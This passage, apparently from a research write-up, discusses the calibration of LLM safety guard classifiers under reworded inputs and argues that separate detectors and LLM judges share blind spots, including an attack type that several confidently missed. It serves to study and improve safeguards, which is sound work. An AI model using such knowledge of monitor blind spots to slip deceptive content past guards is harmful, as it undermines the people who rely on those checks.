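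They then trained each guard to give every rewording the average of the guard's own scores. This made the verdicts more consistent but lowered accuracy by about one point, because scores drifted towards "safe". Mean ECE across the six guards stayed at 0.273. Training with a target usually set below the average safety score lowered ECE to 0.242 and raised accuracy by about 2.5 points. The averaging was part of further training rather than done at the time of use, but the result shows that agreement between wordings can increase without any gain in calibration.

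Adding more instructions will probably help little, mainly because even separate models share blind spots. Biswas found one kind of attack that detectors from two companies confidently missed, and a general model used as a judge missed it too. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites work by Rao and Callison-Burch in which decision models such as Jev and general-purpose judges made errors on the same items. Instructions to a single model have even more in common, so the model may judge a deceptive message safe under all of them, leaving no disagreement to signal the error.
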